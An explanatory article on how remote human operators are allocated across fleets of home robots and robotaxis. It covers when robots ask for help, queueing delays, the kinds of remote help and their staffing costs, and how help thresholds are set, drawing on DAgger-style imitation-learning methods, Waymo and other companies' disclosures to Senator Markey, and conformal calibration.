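# Allocating remote human supervisors across fleets of uncertain robots

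## What remote supervision of a robot fleet involves

In remote supervision of a robot fleet, a few people help many robots over a network. The robots do most of their work alone, and a person steps in when a robot gets stuck or when its software estimates that the robot is likely to fail. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists Amazon, Waymo and Zoox among the companies that supervise warehouse robots or self-driving taxis this way.

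A home robot clearing a kitchen table may stop with a wine glass in its gripper and request a person's help putting it into a partly loaded dishwasher rack. If four robots in other homes have already asked for help and both supervisors on duty are busy, the robot has to wait, holding the glass, until its turn comes.

### What makes the robots a fleet

Hoque and colleagues define a fleet as a set of independent robots that run the same policy at the same time in separate environments, such as different kitchens, so that one robot's actions don't affect the others. A policy is the learned program that turns what a robot senses into its next action. Robots in a swarm, by contrast, have to coordinate to reach a common goal. The formal version has N robots and M people, with M much smaller than N. A person can help only one robot at a time, and a robot has at most one helper.

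Real fleets fit this definition loosely. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which trained shared policies on up to 96 physical robots, allows for individual robots running different versions of the policy during training. The assumption that robots are independent holds less well. In the 96-robot run, some faults had a common cause. In one case, a host computer ran out of memory and four robots halted at once. Robots on a street can also block each other. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, according to a comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis blocked others, so freeing one vehicle could require moving another first. Home robots in separate houses won't block each other, but they can still depend on the same servers, and they share any weaknesses in their common policy.

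Suppose the robot with the glass belongs to a fleet of 100 home robots, each in a different household. They all run the same policy and request help from the same small team of remote operators. The fleet is hypothetical, and all figures for it are assumptions.

### One request from start to finish

While the robot moves, two computations run side by side. In one, the policy chooses the movements. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, it chooses about one second of movement at a time, using three camera images, the joint positions and a written instruction. The other computation produces a number that indicates how well the robot is doing. This number can be an uncertainty estimate, which measures how unsure the policy is of the right action, for example by the disagreement among several trained copies of it. It can also be a risk estimate, which is the predicted probability that the robot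 will fail or enter a forbidden state if it continues alone. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes ThriftyDAgger, a well-known method, as using both. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) instead uses a separate model to score the robot's progress on the task between 0 and 1 from the camera images. A sharp fall in the score suggests that the robot dropped an object, and a long flat stretch suggests that it keeps missing its grasp.

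The software then compares the number with a threshold. In the kitchen, the copies of the policy propose different places in the rack for the glass, their disagreement crosses the threshold, and the robot sends a help request. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) uses a cruder trigger for comparison, which fires when a robot has moved less than four centimetres in over twelve seconds.

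After sending the request, the robot enters its fallback state, which is whatever it does by itself until help comes. In this case, it stands still and grips the glass. The queuing delay is the time from the request until an operator starts helping the robot. It depends on how many other robots are waiting and on the allocation rule, which decides which robot each free operator helps next. The familiar rule is first come, first served, but an operator who followed it strictly would help a vacuum cleaner before a robot holding a kettle if the vacuum cleaner had sent its request first.

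Handling time begins when a remote operator, a person who helps the robot over the network, opens the request. It includes the time needed to understand the scene, which is easy to underestimate. Hoque and colleagues explicitly leave this time out of their model by assuming that operators have perfect awareness of every robot's situation and switch between robots without delay. A real operator shown an unfamiliar kitchen must first work out what the robot was trying to do and why it stopped.

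The operator can then help through remote assistance or teleoperation. In remote assistance, the operator gives information or advice, for instance by marking a free slot in the rack, and the robot's own software keeps control of its movements. In teleoperation, the operator controls the movements directly and guides the robot to place the glass. Some faults can't be fixed remotely. Hoque and colleagues count these separately as "hard resets", and in their trial with physical robot arms somebody had to reach in and move a small cube by hand. If the glass has already shattered on the floor, a remote operator can keep the robot away from the pieces, but a person in the house will probably have to sweep them up.

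The last stage is recording the intervention. If the policy no longer changes, the help benefits only that robot on that occasion. If the fleet is still learning, the record becomes training data. During its first phase of training, *Learning from Fleet Experience* labels every frame of a successful run as the work of either the policy or a human. The policy then learns only from stretches, typically a second long, in which the human supplied every action. The software also skips the start of each takeover, because people hesitate or jerk the controls just after the switch. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses 16 two-armed robots, also stores the robots' autonomous runs, including failures, alongside human corrections. It sends an updated policy to the whole fleet every 50 training steps. The way one operator places a glass, even clumsily, can therefore change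 how every robot in the fleet handles glasses.

### Why a cluttered home makes a policy unsure

Copies of a policy that learned from the same demonstrations tend to agree in situations that resemble those demonstrations and to disagree elsewhere. Homes present many unfamiliar situations, with objects the demonstrators never used in arrangements nobody planned. Small errors make this worse, since each one can move the robot into a position that no demonstrator visited. Two simulated benchmarks show how much clutter alone can reduce success. Li, Eret and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPRO*, tested three policies on 80 household tasks with and without obstacles in the robot's path. The best policy succeeded in 70% of attempts in clean scenes and 61% in cluttered ones, even though half of its training demonstrations for these tasks came from cluttered scenes. The likely reasons include collisions,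 failed grasps and visual confusion. Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, gave the policies no training on the benchmark's own tasks and found that success at picking up an object fell by more than half when five or more other objects stood close to it. In the scenes they examined, nearly all of the drop came from robots going for the wrong object. Both groups measured failures, not uncertainty. A robot's copies may all agree on reaching for the wrong cup, in which case it sends no request for help.

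### Who decides that a robot needs help

In the kitchen example, the robot alerted a person. Alternatively, a person can watch the robot and decide when to take over. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) calls this "human-gated" control. In a robot-gated system, the robot's software decides when to switch control between the robot and a human, using a criterion it computes as the robot operates.

With human gating, a person watching the robot can catch confident mistakes that an uncertainty estimate misses, and nobody has to choose a threshold. Robot gating needs more preparation. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) criticizes earlier robot gates for requiring either tuning for each task or a hand-picked target rate of interventions.

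Under human gating, a supervisor has to watch every robot in service, including those that are doing fine, so doubling the number of robots doubles the watching whether or not anything goes wrong. Under robot gating, operators attend only to the robots that request help, and a better policy can reduce the number of requests per robot, which frees operators to supervise more robots. Hoque and colleagues consider even a small fleet difficult for one person to monitor and control, and they cite earlier research showing that people tire and cannot focus effectively on many robots at once.

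Jiang and colleagues measured some of this burden. Twenty participants, mostly novices, each supervised one four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area in three ten-minute sessions. They also had to check the robot's identifications of objects, which kept them from watching the map continuously. The robot gave no alerts in one session, alerts based on fixed thresholds in another, and alerts based on a learned rule in a third. The learned rule estimated whether the robot could recover alone and whether a human could help. The average score on a standard workload questionnaire was 51.5 with no alerts, 43.8 with fixed thresholds and 39.5 with the learned rule. The robot also covered the most ground with the learned rule, 678 square metres compared with 569 with no alerts. The study did not test several robots at once, but it seems unlikely that the same people could have supervised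 twenty.

Some of the largest experiments on physical robots still use human gating, in which a person watches the robots and decides when to take over. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, operators did this during the first phase of training. The project then stopped collecting corrections because it is difficult to add teleoperators as fast as robots, although people still labelled each run as a success or a failure and reset the scenes. In *Learning while Deploying*, a human also judged when a run needed correcting. Those 96 robots were all at one site. A service in private homes has robots spread across a city, and watching them continuously would also require constant video from inside each home.

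The argument for robot gating at scale is stronger than the evidence for it. Hoque and colleagues tested it with 100 robots only in simulation, with software standing in for the ten humans, and their physical trial used four robot arms and two people.

### More requests, longer queues

When robots request help themselves, each one decides based on its own situation, but they all share the same few operators. A robot with a lower threshold for requesting help will ask sooner and make fewer mistakes on its own. The extra requests do little harm while operators have time to spare, but when operators are busy, each one lengthens the wait for the robots behind it.

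Suppose a robot holding a wet glass over a tiled floor is waiting for a human supervisor. The three robots directly ahead of it in the queue have all asked whether a sock on the floor belongs in the laundry. Each could have guessed, and the worst result would have been a clean sock in the wash. The longer the robot with the glass waits, the more likely it is that its grip slips or a child walks underneath. Each of the four robots behaved sensibly on its own, but their cautious setting made the kitchen more dangerous by delaying help with the glass.

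*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models the same conflict mathematically for software agents that share one person. Each agent has a task with a piece of information missing. It can search for the information, ask the person, or work on the parts of the task that don't depend on it. The model adds up four penalties: one for every period in which a task remains unfinished, weighted by the task's urgency; one for each search; one for each question, since it interrupts the person; and one for each answer. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. One agent's question can therefore delay another agent's task, and the first agent's own penalties don't include that delay.

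Two results from the model are relevant to robots. First, whether an agent should ask a question depends on more than its own uncertainty. If it has other work to do, asking early can help, because the answer may arrive while it is busy. Second, no policy that considers each task separately is optimal, because which question the person should answer first depends on everything else that is waiting. The model only partly fits home robots. It treats each period of delay as equally harmful, which is a fair description of a late purchase order. But a robot holding a glass usually has nothing else to do, and its delay may do no harm for a minute and then a great deal in one second.

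Robots can avoid more requests for help when the estimates behind those requests are better. With fixed thresholds, Jiang and colleagues counted an average of 17 alerts per session, and only 47% of them led to an intervention followed by measurable progress. With the learned rule, the average fell to 10.7 alerts, 63% of which led to such an intervention, and the robot still explored more. Better-timed requests can therefore improve both caution and queue length.

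A very high threshold for requesting help could produce few requests and still keep the operators busy, because each request would take so long to handle. A robot that asks too late may already have failed in a way that takes far longer to fix. For this reason, Hoque and colleagues favour teleoperating an endangered robot to safety before it needs a lengthy hard reset.

The clearest public example of precautionary requests causing a backlog comes from robotaxis. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its vehicles treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check, a practice the company adopted "out of an abundance of caution" in its early deployment. During the San Francisco power cut, these requests spiked and formed a backlog, and the late responses added to congestion on already jammed streets.

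## Choosing what the remote person does

The kind of help a service offers largely determines how many operators it needs. An operator takes a few seconds to confirm that a traffic signal is dark, but can take most of an hour to guide a robot through a load of laundry. The kind of help also affects how good the network must be and whom the company can hire.

An operator has the least control when only answering a question, such as whether a bowl on the counter is dirty. The operator has slightly more when suggesting a path or a grasp for the robot's software to carry out. The operator can also teleoperate the robot, either for a few seconds or through a whole chore that the household has booked. If no remote help works, the company has to send someone to reset the robot.

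Suppose each robot in the hypothetical fleet of 100 home robots runs into two problems per working hour. An operator who needs 15 seconds to answer a question spends 30 seconds per hour on each robot and could serve at most 120 robots. If suggesting a grasp takes 45 seconds, the limit falls to 40. A takeover may involve only 20 seconds of movement, but the operator also has to study the kitchen beforehand and check afterwards that the robot can carry on. If the whole process takes 90 seconds, the limit is 20. These limits assume that operators never rest and requests never overlap, so a real team would need more people. The times and ratios in the table are illustrative assumptions.

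| Kind of help | Handling time | Sensitivity to network delay | Skill needed | Most robots per operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | 15 seconds | Low, unless the scene is changing | Reading a scene correctly | 120 |
| Suggesting a path or grasp | 45 seconds | Low, if the software checks the current scene before moving | Knowing what the robot can physically do | 40 |
| Taking over briefly | 90 seconds | High | Controlling the robot's arms or wheels | 20 |
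| Running a booked chore | 1 hour | High throughout | The same control, sustained for an hour | 1 during the session |
| Sending someone | 1 hour, including travel | None | Repairing, cleaning and lifting on site | Depends on field staff |

Network delay matters most when the operator controls the movement directly. If pictures and commands together take 0.3 seconds to cross the network, a gripper moving at 20 centimetres per second travels six centimetres in that time, and further while the operator reacts. The delay matters less when the operator only judges whether a bowl is dirty, because the bowl doesn't change in 0.3 seconds.

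Quicker help only works if the robot can do the rest by itself. Once it knows that the bowl is dirty, it still has to pick the bowl up. If its grasp keeps slipping, answering more questions won't help, and a takeover is the better use of the operator's time even though it takes six times as long.

### Questions and suggested paths on the road

The most detailed public accounts of remote assistance concern self-driving vehicles. On 3 February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote staff to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told the senator that Aurora's driverless trucks can request advice, for instance about an unusual road closure, but that its staff cannot drive them remotely. If nobody responds, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off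 the freeway.

Waymo's remote agents answer requests from the driving software instead of watching vehicles continuously. The software sends a request when it meets an ambiguous scene, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. The system assigns the request to an available agent certified for that type of question, who returns to a shared pool after answering. In its letter to Markey, Waymo described the average time from request to advice as "a matter of seconds", including network delay and the agent's thinking time. The software can reject the advice and, according to Waymo, resolves the "vast majority" of its requests itself before an agent answers. A home robot could likewise keep examining the scene while it waits and cancel its request if the answer becomes clear.

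Remote agents answer questions ranging from whether a car is clean or occupied to how it should get around an obstacle. One example of path advice came after a Waymo vehicle struck a student in Santa Monica, California. The student reported minor injuries. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, a remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the vehicle directions to the kerb.

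A Motional vehicle stops and sends a proposed plan with its request. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get past a blocked pickup area. May Mobility's agents also approve or suggest driving choices. Judging a plan is probably quicker than inventing one, though a busy agent may be tempted to approve too readily. Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026, after its software became better at avoiding them. These shares show that the mix of problems changed, but not whether the total number of requests fell.

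Remote staff need some training even when they don't steer the vehicle. Motional's training programme lasts about 60 days. Waymo tests agents separately for each type of request, makes them requalify every six months and withdraws certification immediately after a mistake. About half of its agents work in the Philippines. The most complex incidents go to its Event Response Team, whose senior staff are all based in the United States and deal with collisions, police and towing.

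### Why 43 vehicles per agent is a crude figure

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 vehicles per agent on duty.

Dividing Waymo's fleet total by its 70 agents does not give the number of active vehicles each agent serves. The fleet total includes vehicles parked for charging, cleaning or repair. The 70 agents include the Event Response Team, whose members may spend a long time on a single collision, and other agents can take only the requests that match their certification. No agent has a fixed group of vehicles. Traffic also varies through the day, but Waymo published only one rounded staffing figure.

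Waymo's mileage allows a rough correction. Its vehicles drive just over four million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles an hour. If vehicles in service average 10 to 20 miles per hour, including stops, then about 1,200 to 2,400 are on the road at an average moment, or 17 to 34 per agent. The speed range is an assumption, and the ratio at rush hour could be quite different.

Even with this estimate, we know little about how often the vehicles need help. If each request took an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents working without pause could handle 8,400 requests an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles driven. The true rate is probably well below that limit, because a company that wants answers within seconds has to keep some agents free.

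### What the companies withheld

The leading finding of *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, was that all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles need remote help. Only Waymo's letter included the number of agents on duty, but the company declined to disclose its operator-to-vehicle ratio.

The companies were more open about their staff. Their letters describe background checks, training and rules on alcohol and drugs, and several give shift lengths and break times. Five companies gave some figures for network delay. The investigation found that Waymo was the only one of the seven with remote operators abroad. Its agents in the Philippines need a local driving licence but not a US one, which Markey's office considers a safety risk. Waymo replied that it trains these agents in the road rules of the places where its vehicles drive.

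Waymo argued that figures on how often its vehicles receive remote help would show competitors how its engineering was progressing and how it planned to expand. It also warned that disclosing its technical limits and procedures could create a national security risk. Tesla cited trade secrets. Nuro said that publishing operational details could compromise privacy or create security weaknesses. May Mobility objected that its figures change quickly and that, without a standard definition, comparisons between companies could mislead.

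May Mobility's objection has some merit, because one company might count every request while another counts only those that a human answered. By Waymo's account, the two totals would differ enormously. But Markey had asked for both the frequency of sessions and the share in which human input changed the vehicle's plan, which would have removed much of the ambiguity. The competitive argument is also plausible, since a rival could use the request rate to help estimate the cost of running the service. The security argument is weaker for a simple average, because an attacker would learn very little from the number of requests per thousand miles.

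### A wrong answer that the software accepted

Every company assured Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice from a remote operator, but an incident in Austin, Texas, casts doubt on that. The NTSB's account of the incident, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), is preliminary, and the agency has not determined a probable cause.

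On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. An empty Waymo vehicle coming the other way stopped for it, as Texas law requires. Three other cars drove past the bus. The Waymo vehicle then sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car had passed the bus, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo vehicle drove past while the stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

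Waymo had already recalled its vehicles in December, after Texas officials counted at least 19 cases that school year in which one of them illegally drove past a school bus, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In January, however, the vehicle stopped at first and moved only after a human gave the wrong answer.

Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether the agent saw an outdated picture because of network delay. Neither seems a likely explanation. The agent worked in Michigan, whereas the licensing concern involves Waymo's staff in the Philippines. The bus kept its stop arms out throughout, so a slightly old picture would probably have shown them too. The agent may have misread the image or the question, but the NTSB's preliminary account does not establish this.

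The case also shows why some bad advice may be harder for software to reject. If an agent suggests a path through a cyclist, the vehicle can compare that path with what its own sensors detect. Waymo has published a video in which its software delays a suggested route for this reason. But the software sends a factual question when it is uncertain of the answer, so if the agent wrongly replies that the signals are off, the software may have no strong evidence to the contrary. Answering a question gives the operator the least control over the robot's movements, but a wrong answer can still remove the robot's reason for stopping.

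A home robot might ask an operator whether a pan is hot. If the operator wrongly answers no, the robot could carry the pan to a child, and checking the path for obstacles would not prevent this. The service could require two operators to agree before the robot treats the pan as cool, or have the robot confirm the answer with a temperature sensor. A second operator would double the staff time for that question, from 15 to 30 seconds in the hypothetical fleet. The extra time seems reasonable when one of the possible answers removes a safeguard, but wasteful for a question such as which drawer holds the spoons.

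The incident shows that software's ability to reject advice does not guarantee safety. One incident cannot establish how often software accepts bad advice, and the companies have not published those figures.

### Taking over for a few seconds

Among the seven companies, Tesla gives its remote operators the most control. They can advise the vehicle, change its route, or send fixed commands, such as to move slightly forward or backward, unlock a door or reboot the system. In rare cases, after trying everything else, they can drive the vehicle directly. According to Tesla's letter to Markey, the vehicle must be moving at no more than 2 miles per hour when the operator takes control, and the operator can't drive it faster than 10. Tesla allows this because an operator can move a badly placed vehicle without waiting for a first responder or a company employee.

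Waymo has a narrower tool for vehicles that have stopped in a lane of a fast road. A specialist can prompt the vehicle to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used this tool outside training.

The other five companies told Markey that their remote staff can't drive the vehicles. Aurora sees a security benefit in this, since there is no remote steering function for an intruder to use. The disadvantage is that if neither the software nor remote advice can get a vehicle moving, it has to stay where it is until someone arrives.

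Tesla's fixed commands would also suit home robots. An operator could tell a robot to open its gripper, lower its arm or step back 20 centimetres, and the robot's software would carry out the entire movement. Network delay would matter much less than it does with continuous control, and the operator would need less practice. But fixed commands cover only the movements engineers thought to include. Freeing a wine glass stuck between two plates in a dishwasher probably requires a person to control the arm directly.

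### Running a whole chore by appointment

1X plans to offer help with whole chores for NEO, its soft-bodied humanoid home robot. NEO costs $20,000, or $499 per month, and preorders opened on 28 October 2025. According to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), customers ordered 10,000 robots in five days. In April 2026, 1X was still promising the first deliveries that year and was giving its own staff priority for new robots, for development and testing in homes. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article online in November 2026, still describes the first owners' robots in the future tense, which suggests that customers were still waiting or had only just begun to receive them.

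The first owners can expect only limited autonomy. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* gives opening a door as an example of what NEO can do alone and estimates that anything longer than 30 seconds is probably too much. SMARTmania reports that 1X's own videos show NEO taking a mug from a person and carrying it to the kitchen, watering a plant and putting away dishes. Cooking will be blocked entirely at first. By June 2026, 1X's *NEO* page described the robot as working "autonomously by default", which describes how it normally operates but not how many chores it can finish.

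For chores that NEO doesn't know, the owner can book a session with a 1X employee, whom the company calls an Expert. At the agreed time, the owner uses a voice command or a phone to let the Expert connect. The Expert, who works in the United States, sees through the cameras in the robot's head and controls it with a virtual-reality headset. This is teleoperation, and The Robot Report calls the person a "teleoperator", though 1X usually describes the work as guiding or supervising the robot. Owners can also control NEO themselves with a headset.

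The NEO robot is slow even when a person controls it. In an early press trial, it took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. At that speed, folding 20 items would occupy an operator for 40 minutes. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) reports that the robot's battery lasts four hours, so the operator's time is likely to be scarcer than the robot's.

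Whole-chore sessions are also expensive. Assuming an operator costs $30 an hour, the entire $499 monthly fee pays for fewer than 17 hours of help, or about 33 minutes a day, with nothing left for the robot. If the owners of 10,000 robots each booked half an hour a day, 1X would need 5,000 operator-hours daily, or 625 eight-hour shifts without breaks. These sessions can make sense as a limited extra or as a way to teach the robot, but at this price they can't cover most of a household's work.

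Booking makes demand easier to manage. Suppose each of the 100 households in the hypothetical fleet books one hour a day. If the sessions are spread evenly over ten hours, ten operators can cover them, and the operator ratio is 10 to 1. If everyone wants help during the same two hours in the evening, the service needs 50 operators, and the ratio drops to 2 to 1. The company can prevent this by limiting slots or charging more at popular times. It still needs other operators for robots that get stuck between appointments.

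1X intends the sessions to become less necessary as the robot's software learns from the operator's movements. The Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) has a similar plan for factories. A human operator controls its humanoid robot, AIR, at the start of every job, so the robot can do useful work from its first shift. The company expects AIR to learn the task from recordings of that work, typically within a month, after which the operator would handle only unfamiliar situations. The company also reports that its existing two-armed system achieved 98% reliability on a cable-handling task for an electronics manufacturer.

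These claims come from a manufacturer's press release, but they show how the operator ratio could change as a robot learns. The ratio starts at 1 to 1. Suppose a robot later attempts one task per minute and 98% reliability means it fails 2% of its attempts. It would then need help 1.2 times an hour, and at 90 seconds per takeover, one operator could serve at most 33 such robots. A factory robot has a good chance of reaching that point because it repeats the same task thousands of times. A home robot might fold towels every week but prepare for a dinner party only twice a year, so it may need a person for the party long after it has mastered the towels.

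### Sending someone to the robot

If remote assistance can't resolve a situation, Motional leaves the vehicle safely stopped and may send nearby field staff. Waymo's Event Response Team arranges towing. In these cases, the remote operator must work out what has gone wrong, keep the robot safe and tell the field worker what to bring.

A visit takes far more time than any ordinary request, so even rare failures can use a lot of staff time. If each robot in the hypothetical fleet needs a visit once every 20 working days, the company has to make five visits a day. If each visit takes one hour, including travel, a technician working eight hours a day could look after 160 robots. If the robots are scattered across a large city and each visit takes two hours, the number falls to 80.

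Home robots have an advantage because a resident may be in the next room and can pick up a dropped spoon in seconds, while a technician would need an hour. But the resident may be out, asleep or unable to bend down, and should not have to reach between the arms of a machine that might start moving again. Before asking the resident for help, the operator has to lock the robot's arms and confirm they have stopped.

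## Setting the point at which a robot asks for help

Except for booked chores, remote help usually begins when a value measured by the robot's software crosses a threshold. A service has to decide what its robots should measure and where to set the threshold.

### What the robot can measure

Ensemble variance measures how much several copies of a policy disagree. The copies differ because each learns from a different random sample of the same demonstrations. Suppose three copies of the home robot's policy would place the wine glass 10, 12 and 20 centimetres from the left edge of the dishwasher rack. The average is 14 centimetres, and the three positions differ from it by 4, 2 and 6 centimetres. The variance is the mean of the squares of those differences, about 18.7. If the positions were 12, 12 and 13 centimetres, it would be about 0.2. A real action also includes rotating and closing the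 gripper, so *ThriftyDAgger* computes a variance for each component of the action and averages them. Researchers often use this variance to estimate novelty, which is how far a situation is from anything in the demonstrations.

Another approach is to predict whether a human would act differently from the policy. The robot can't observe this without involving a human, so a separate classifier learns to predict it from recorded situations that contain both the human's action and the action the policy proposed. But how serious a disagreement is depends on the situation. A three-centimetre difference hardly matters while an empty gripper crosses the room, but it can break a glass between two plates.

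A learned critic estimates the robot's chance of finishing the task from its current situation. During training, the target value is 1 if the task is complete, and otherwise the critic's estimate for the next moment multiplied by a discount slightly below 1. With repeated training, high values spread back from completed tasks to the situations that led to them. The risk estimate is 1 minus the value. Because of the discount, it isn't exactly a probability of failure. With a discount of 0.99, a robot that is certain to succeed in 20 steps has a value of 0.82 and a risk of 0.18. This is tolerable as long as dangerous situations still get higher risk estimates than safe ones.

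A critic can recognise a familiar but delicate step, such as lowering a glass into a tight slot, which a novelty estimate would miss. In unfamiliar situations the critic's estimates become unreliable, so novelty is the better signal.

### How four methods chose the moment to ask

These measurements come from research on imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert. In the basic method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), the policy acts and the expert supplies the correct action for every situation it reaches, which takes a great deal of the expert's time.

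*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger to reduce this burden. Its policy drove a simulated racing car from camera images, and the expert was a rule-based program that knew where the other cars were. A classifier predicted whether the policy's steering would differ from the expert's by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. This threshold marked roughly 20% of the initial training examples as unsafe. On three unfamiliar tracks, a policy with only basic training drove perfectly when the classifier could hand control to the expert. The expert drove 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic. After three more rounds of training, mostly on situations the classifier had flagged, the policy drove perfectly alone. It improved much faster than a policy trained with ordinary DAgger.

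The expert program could take over instantly, but a remote operator needs time to open a request and make sense of an unfamiliar kitchen. In one additional run, Zhang and Cho trained the classifier to predict disagreement a second ahead and saw a similar trend, but a second is still far too short for a remote operator.

In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) argued that a single threshold on disagreement between the policy and the expert is too strict in open space and too lax near a wall. Their rule let the policy act only if its ensemble variance was low and its action was close to the expert's. On a simulated pendulum, they compared the two criteria with each set to let the policy act alone in the same share of situations. The variance criterion let it act mainly near situations the expert had demonstrated, while the disagreement criterion also let it act in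 scattered, often dangerous situations where it happened to agree with the expert. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the variance criterion produced a better policy for the same loss in the joint performance of policy and expert. Combining both criteria was more cautious and improved the joint performance, but it improved the policy at only one of five settings, and only slightly.

EnsembleDAgger is difficult to use in a home fleet. *CubeDAgger* (2025) points out that the expert has to supply an action at every step, which no operator could do for 20 robots at once. A service could use the variance criterion alone, but the method relies on experts avoiding danger, so that unfamiliar situations are also the risky ones. Someone demonstrating how to load wine glasses comes close to breaking one every time, so the risky situations are familiar too. Menda and colleagues acknowledged this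 weakness and offered no method for choosing the thresholds.

SafeDAgger used the same threshold to start and end help, so a robot near that threshold could repeatedly switch between autonomous and human control. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) set a stricter threshold for ending help. Once a human has control, the software compares the human's actual movements with those the policy would have made and returns control to the robot only when the two are close.

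Fewer, longer interventions can save time because each change of control between robot and human takes time. Suppose an action takes one unit of time and a change of control takes ten. If the human performs 20 actions in ten takeovers of two actions each, control changes 20 times and the total is 220 units. If the human performs the same number of actions in two takeovers of ten, control changes only four times and the total is 60 units.

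On three simulated movement tasks, LazyDAgger needed 46% to 79% fewer changes of control than SafeDAgger. When a physical robot had to smooth, align and fold a crumpled cloth, LazyDAgger succeeded in eight of ten attempts and SafeDAgger in two. LazyDAgger needed 21 changes of control compared with SafeDAgger's 53, though the human performed more actions, 43 compared with 34. Both of LazyDAgger's failures and three of SafeDAgger's happened because the robot didn't request help when it needed it. LazyDAgger's separate threshold for ending help prevented premature handbacks, but it used the same rule as SafeDAgger for starting help and so did not address missed requests.

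*ThriftyDAgger* sets its thresholds from the share of time steps at which the user wants the robot to request help, for example 1%. It scores the novelty of every situation the robot has visited and sets the threshold so that only 1% of the scores exceed it. It does the same for risk. Either score can trigger a request, so the combined rate can reach almost twice the target. In a simulated test with a 1% target, novelty triggered a switch at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%.

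In that test, a robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. After training with ThriftyDAgger, the policy succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 when a human decided when to intervene, 48 with LazyDAgger and 24 with SafeDAgger. Removing either novelty or risk reduced the successes to 49. ThriftyDAgger required more human actions during training, about 44 per successful attempt compared with 20 when the human decided when to intervene. In a cable-routing trial with a physical surgical robot, the policy succeeded alone in 12 of 15 attempts and in all 15 with help.

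Ten people also supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session and requested 7.9 interventions, compared with 5.1 tasks and 10 interventions under LazyDAgger. This result is the most relevant to an operator shared among robots, but three robots and ten participants are a small basis for planning a service.

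A home service also needs to convert the budget from a share of checks into requests per hour. A robot that checks its scores once a second makes 3,600 checks an hour, so a 1% budget would flag 36 of them. In the hypothetical fleet, each robot makes two requests per working hour. Several flagged seconds in a row may produce only one request, but the right budget is probably still well below 1%.

### What 194 extra requests buy

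Suppose the robots in the hypothetical fleet attempt 1,000 tasks, of which 50 would fail without help. The service can choose between two thresholds. The higher one catches 90% of the failures and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other 950 attempts. The lower one catches 98% and raises a false alarm on 30%.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 45 | 49 |
| False alarms | 95 | 285 |
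| Total requests | 140 | 334 |
| Failures missed | 5 | 1 |

The lower threshold generates 194 extra requests and catches four more failures, or about 49 requests per additional failure. At 90 seconds per takeover, the extra requests take 4.9 hours of operator time, or 73 minutes per additional failure. If an operator can settle each case by answering a 15-second question, the time falls to about 12 minutes per additional failure.

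Whether 73 minutes of work is worthwhile depends on the failure it prevents. That is far too much work to keep a clean sock out of the wash, but well worth it to stop a robot from dropping a kettle of boiling water near a child. The service should therefore use a lower threshold for kettles than for laundry, even if the scores come from the same policy.

The calculation assumes that an operator who receives a request can prevent the failure. Under the lower threshold, 85% of requests would be false alarms, compared with 68% under the higher one. Operators who see so many false alarms may stop looking closely, and the longer queue could delay help for the robots that need it, so the lower threshold may prevent fewer than four additional failures.

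### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration sets the threshold to meet a target rate of missed requests. Suppose the target is to miss at most 10% of the cases in which a robot needs help, and engineers have recorded 99 such cases. They sort the robots' scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold at the tenth lowest. If a new case comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places among the recorded scores. It falls below the threshold only in the lowest ten places, so the chance of a missed request is at most 10%.

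This guarantee holds even if the score is useless. With random scores, the procedure would still catch about 90% of failures, but it would also request help on about 90% of successful attempts. The bound on missed requests therefore doesn't indicate how much work the operators will have.

The bound can fail when the whole fleet meets a new condition. Suppose all 100 households put up Christmas decorations in the same week, and every copy of the policy confidently mistakes glass baubles for fruit, so the robots' scores stay low while they squeeze the baubles. If 40% of these new failures score below the threshold, the service misses four times the 10% it calibrated for. A strange ornament in one home would barely change the fleet's average miss rate, but here every robot makes the same mistake at once. A policy update can also invalidate the bound, even if the homes stay the same, because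 the new policy may produce different scores and fail in different ways.

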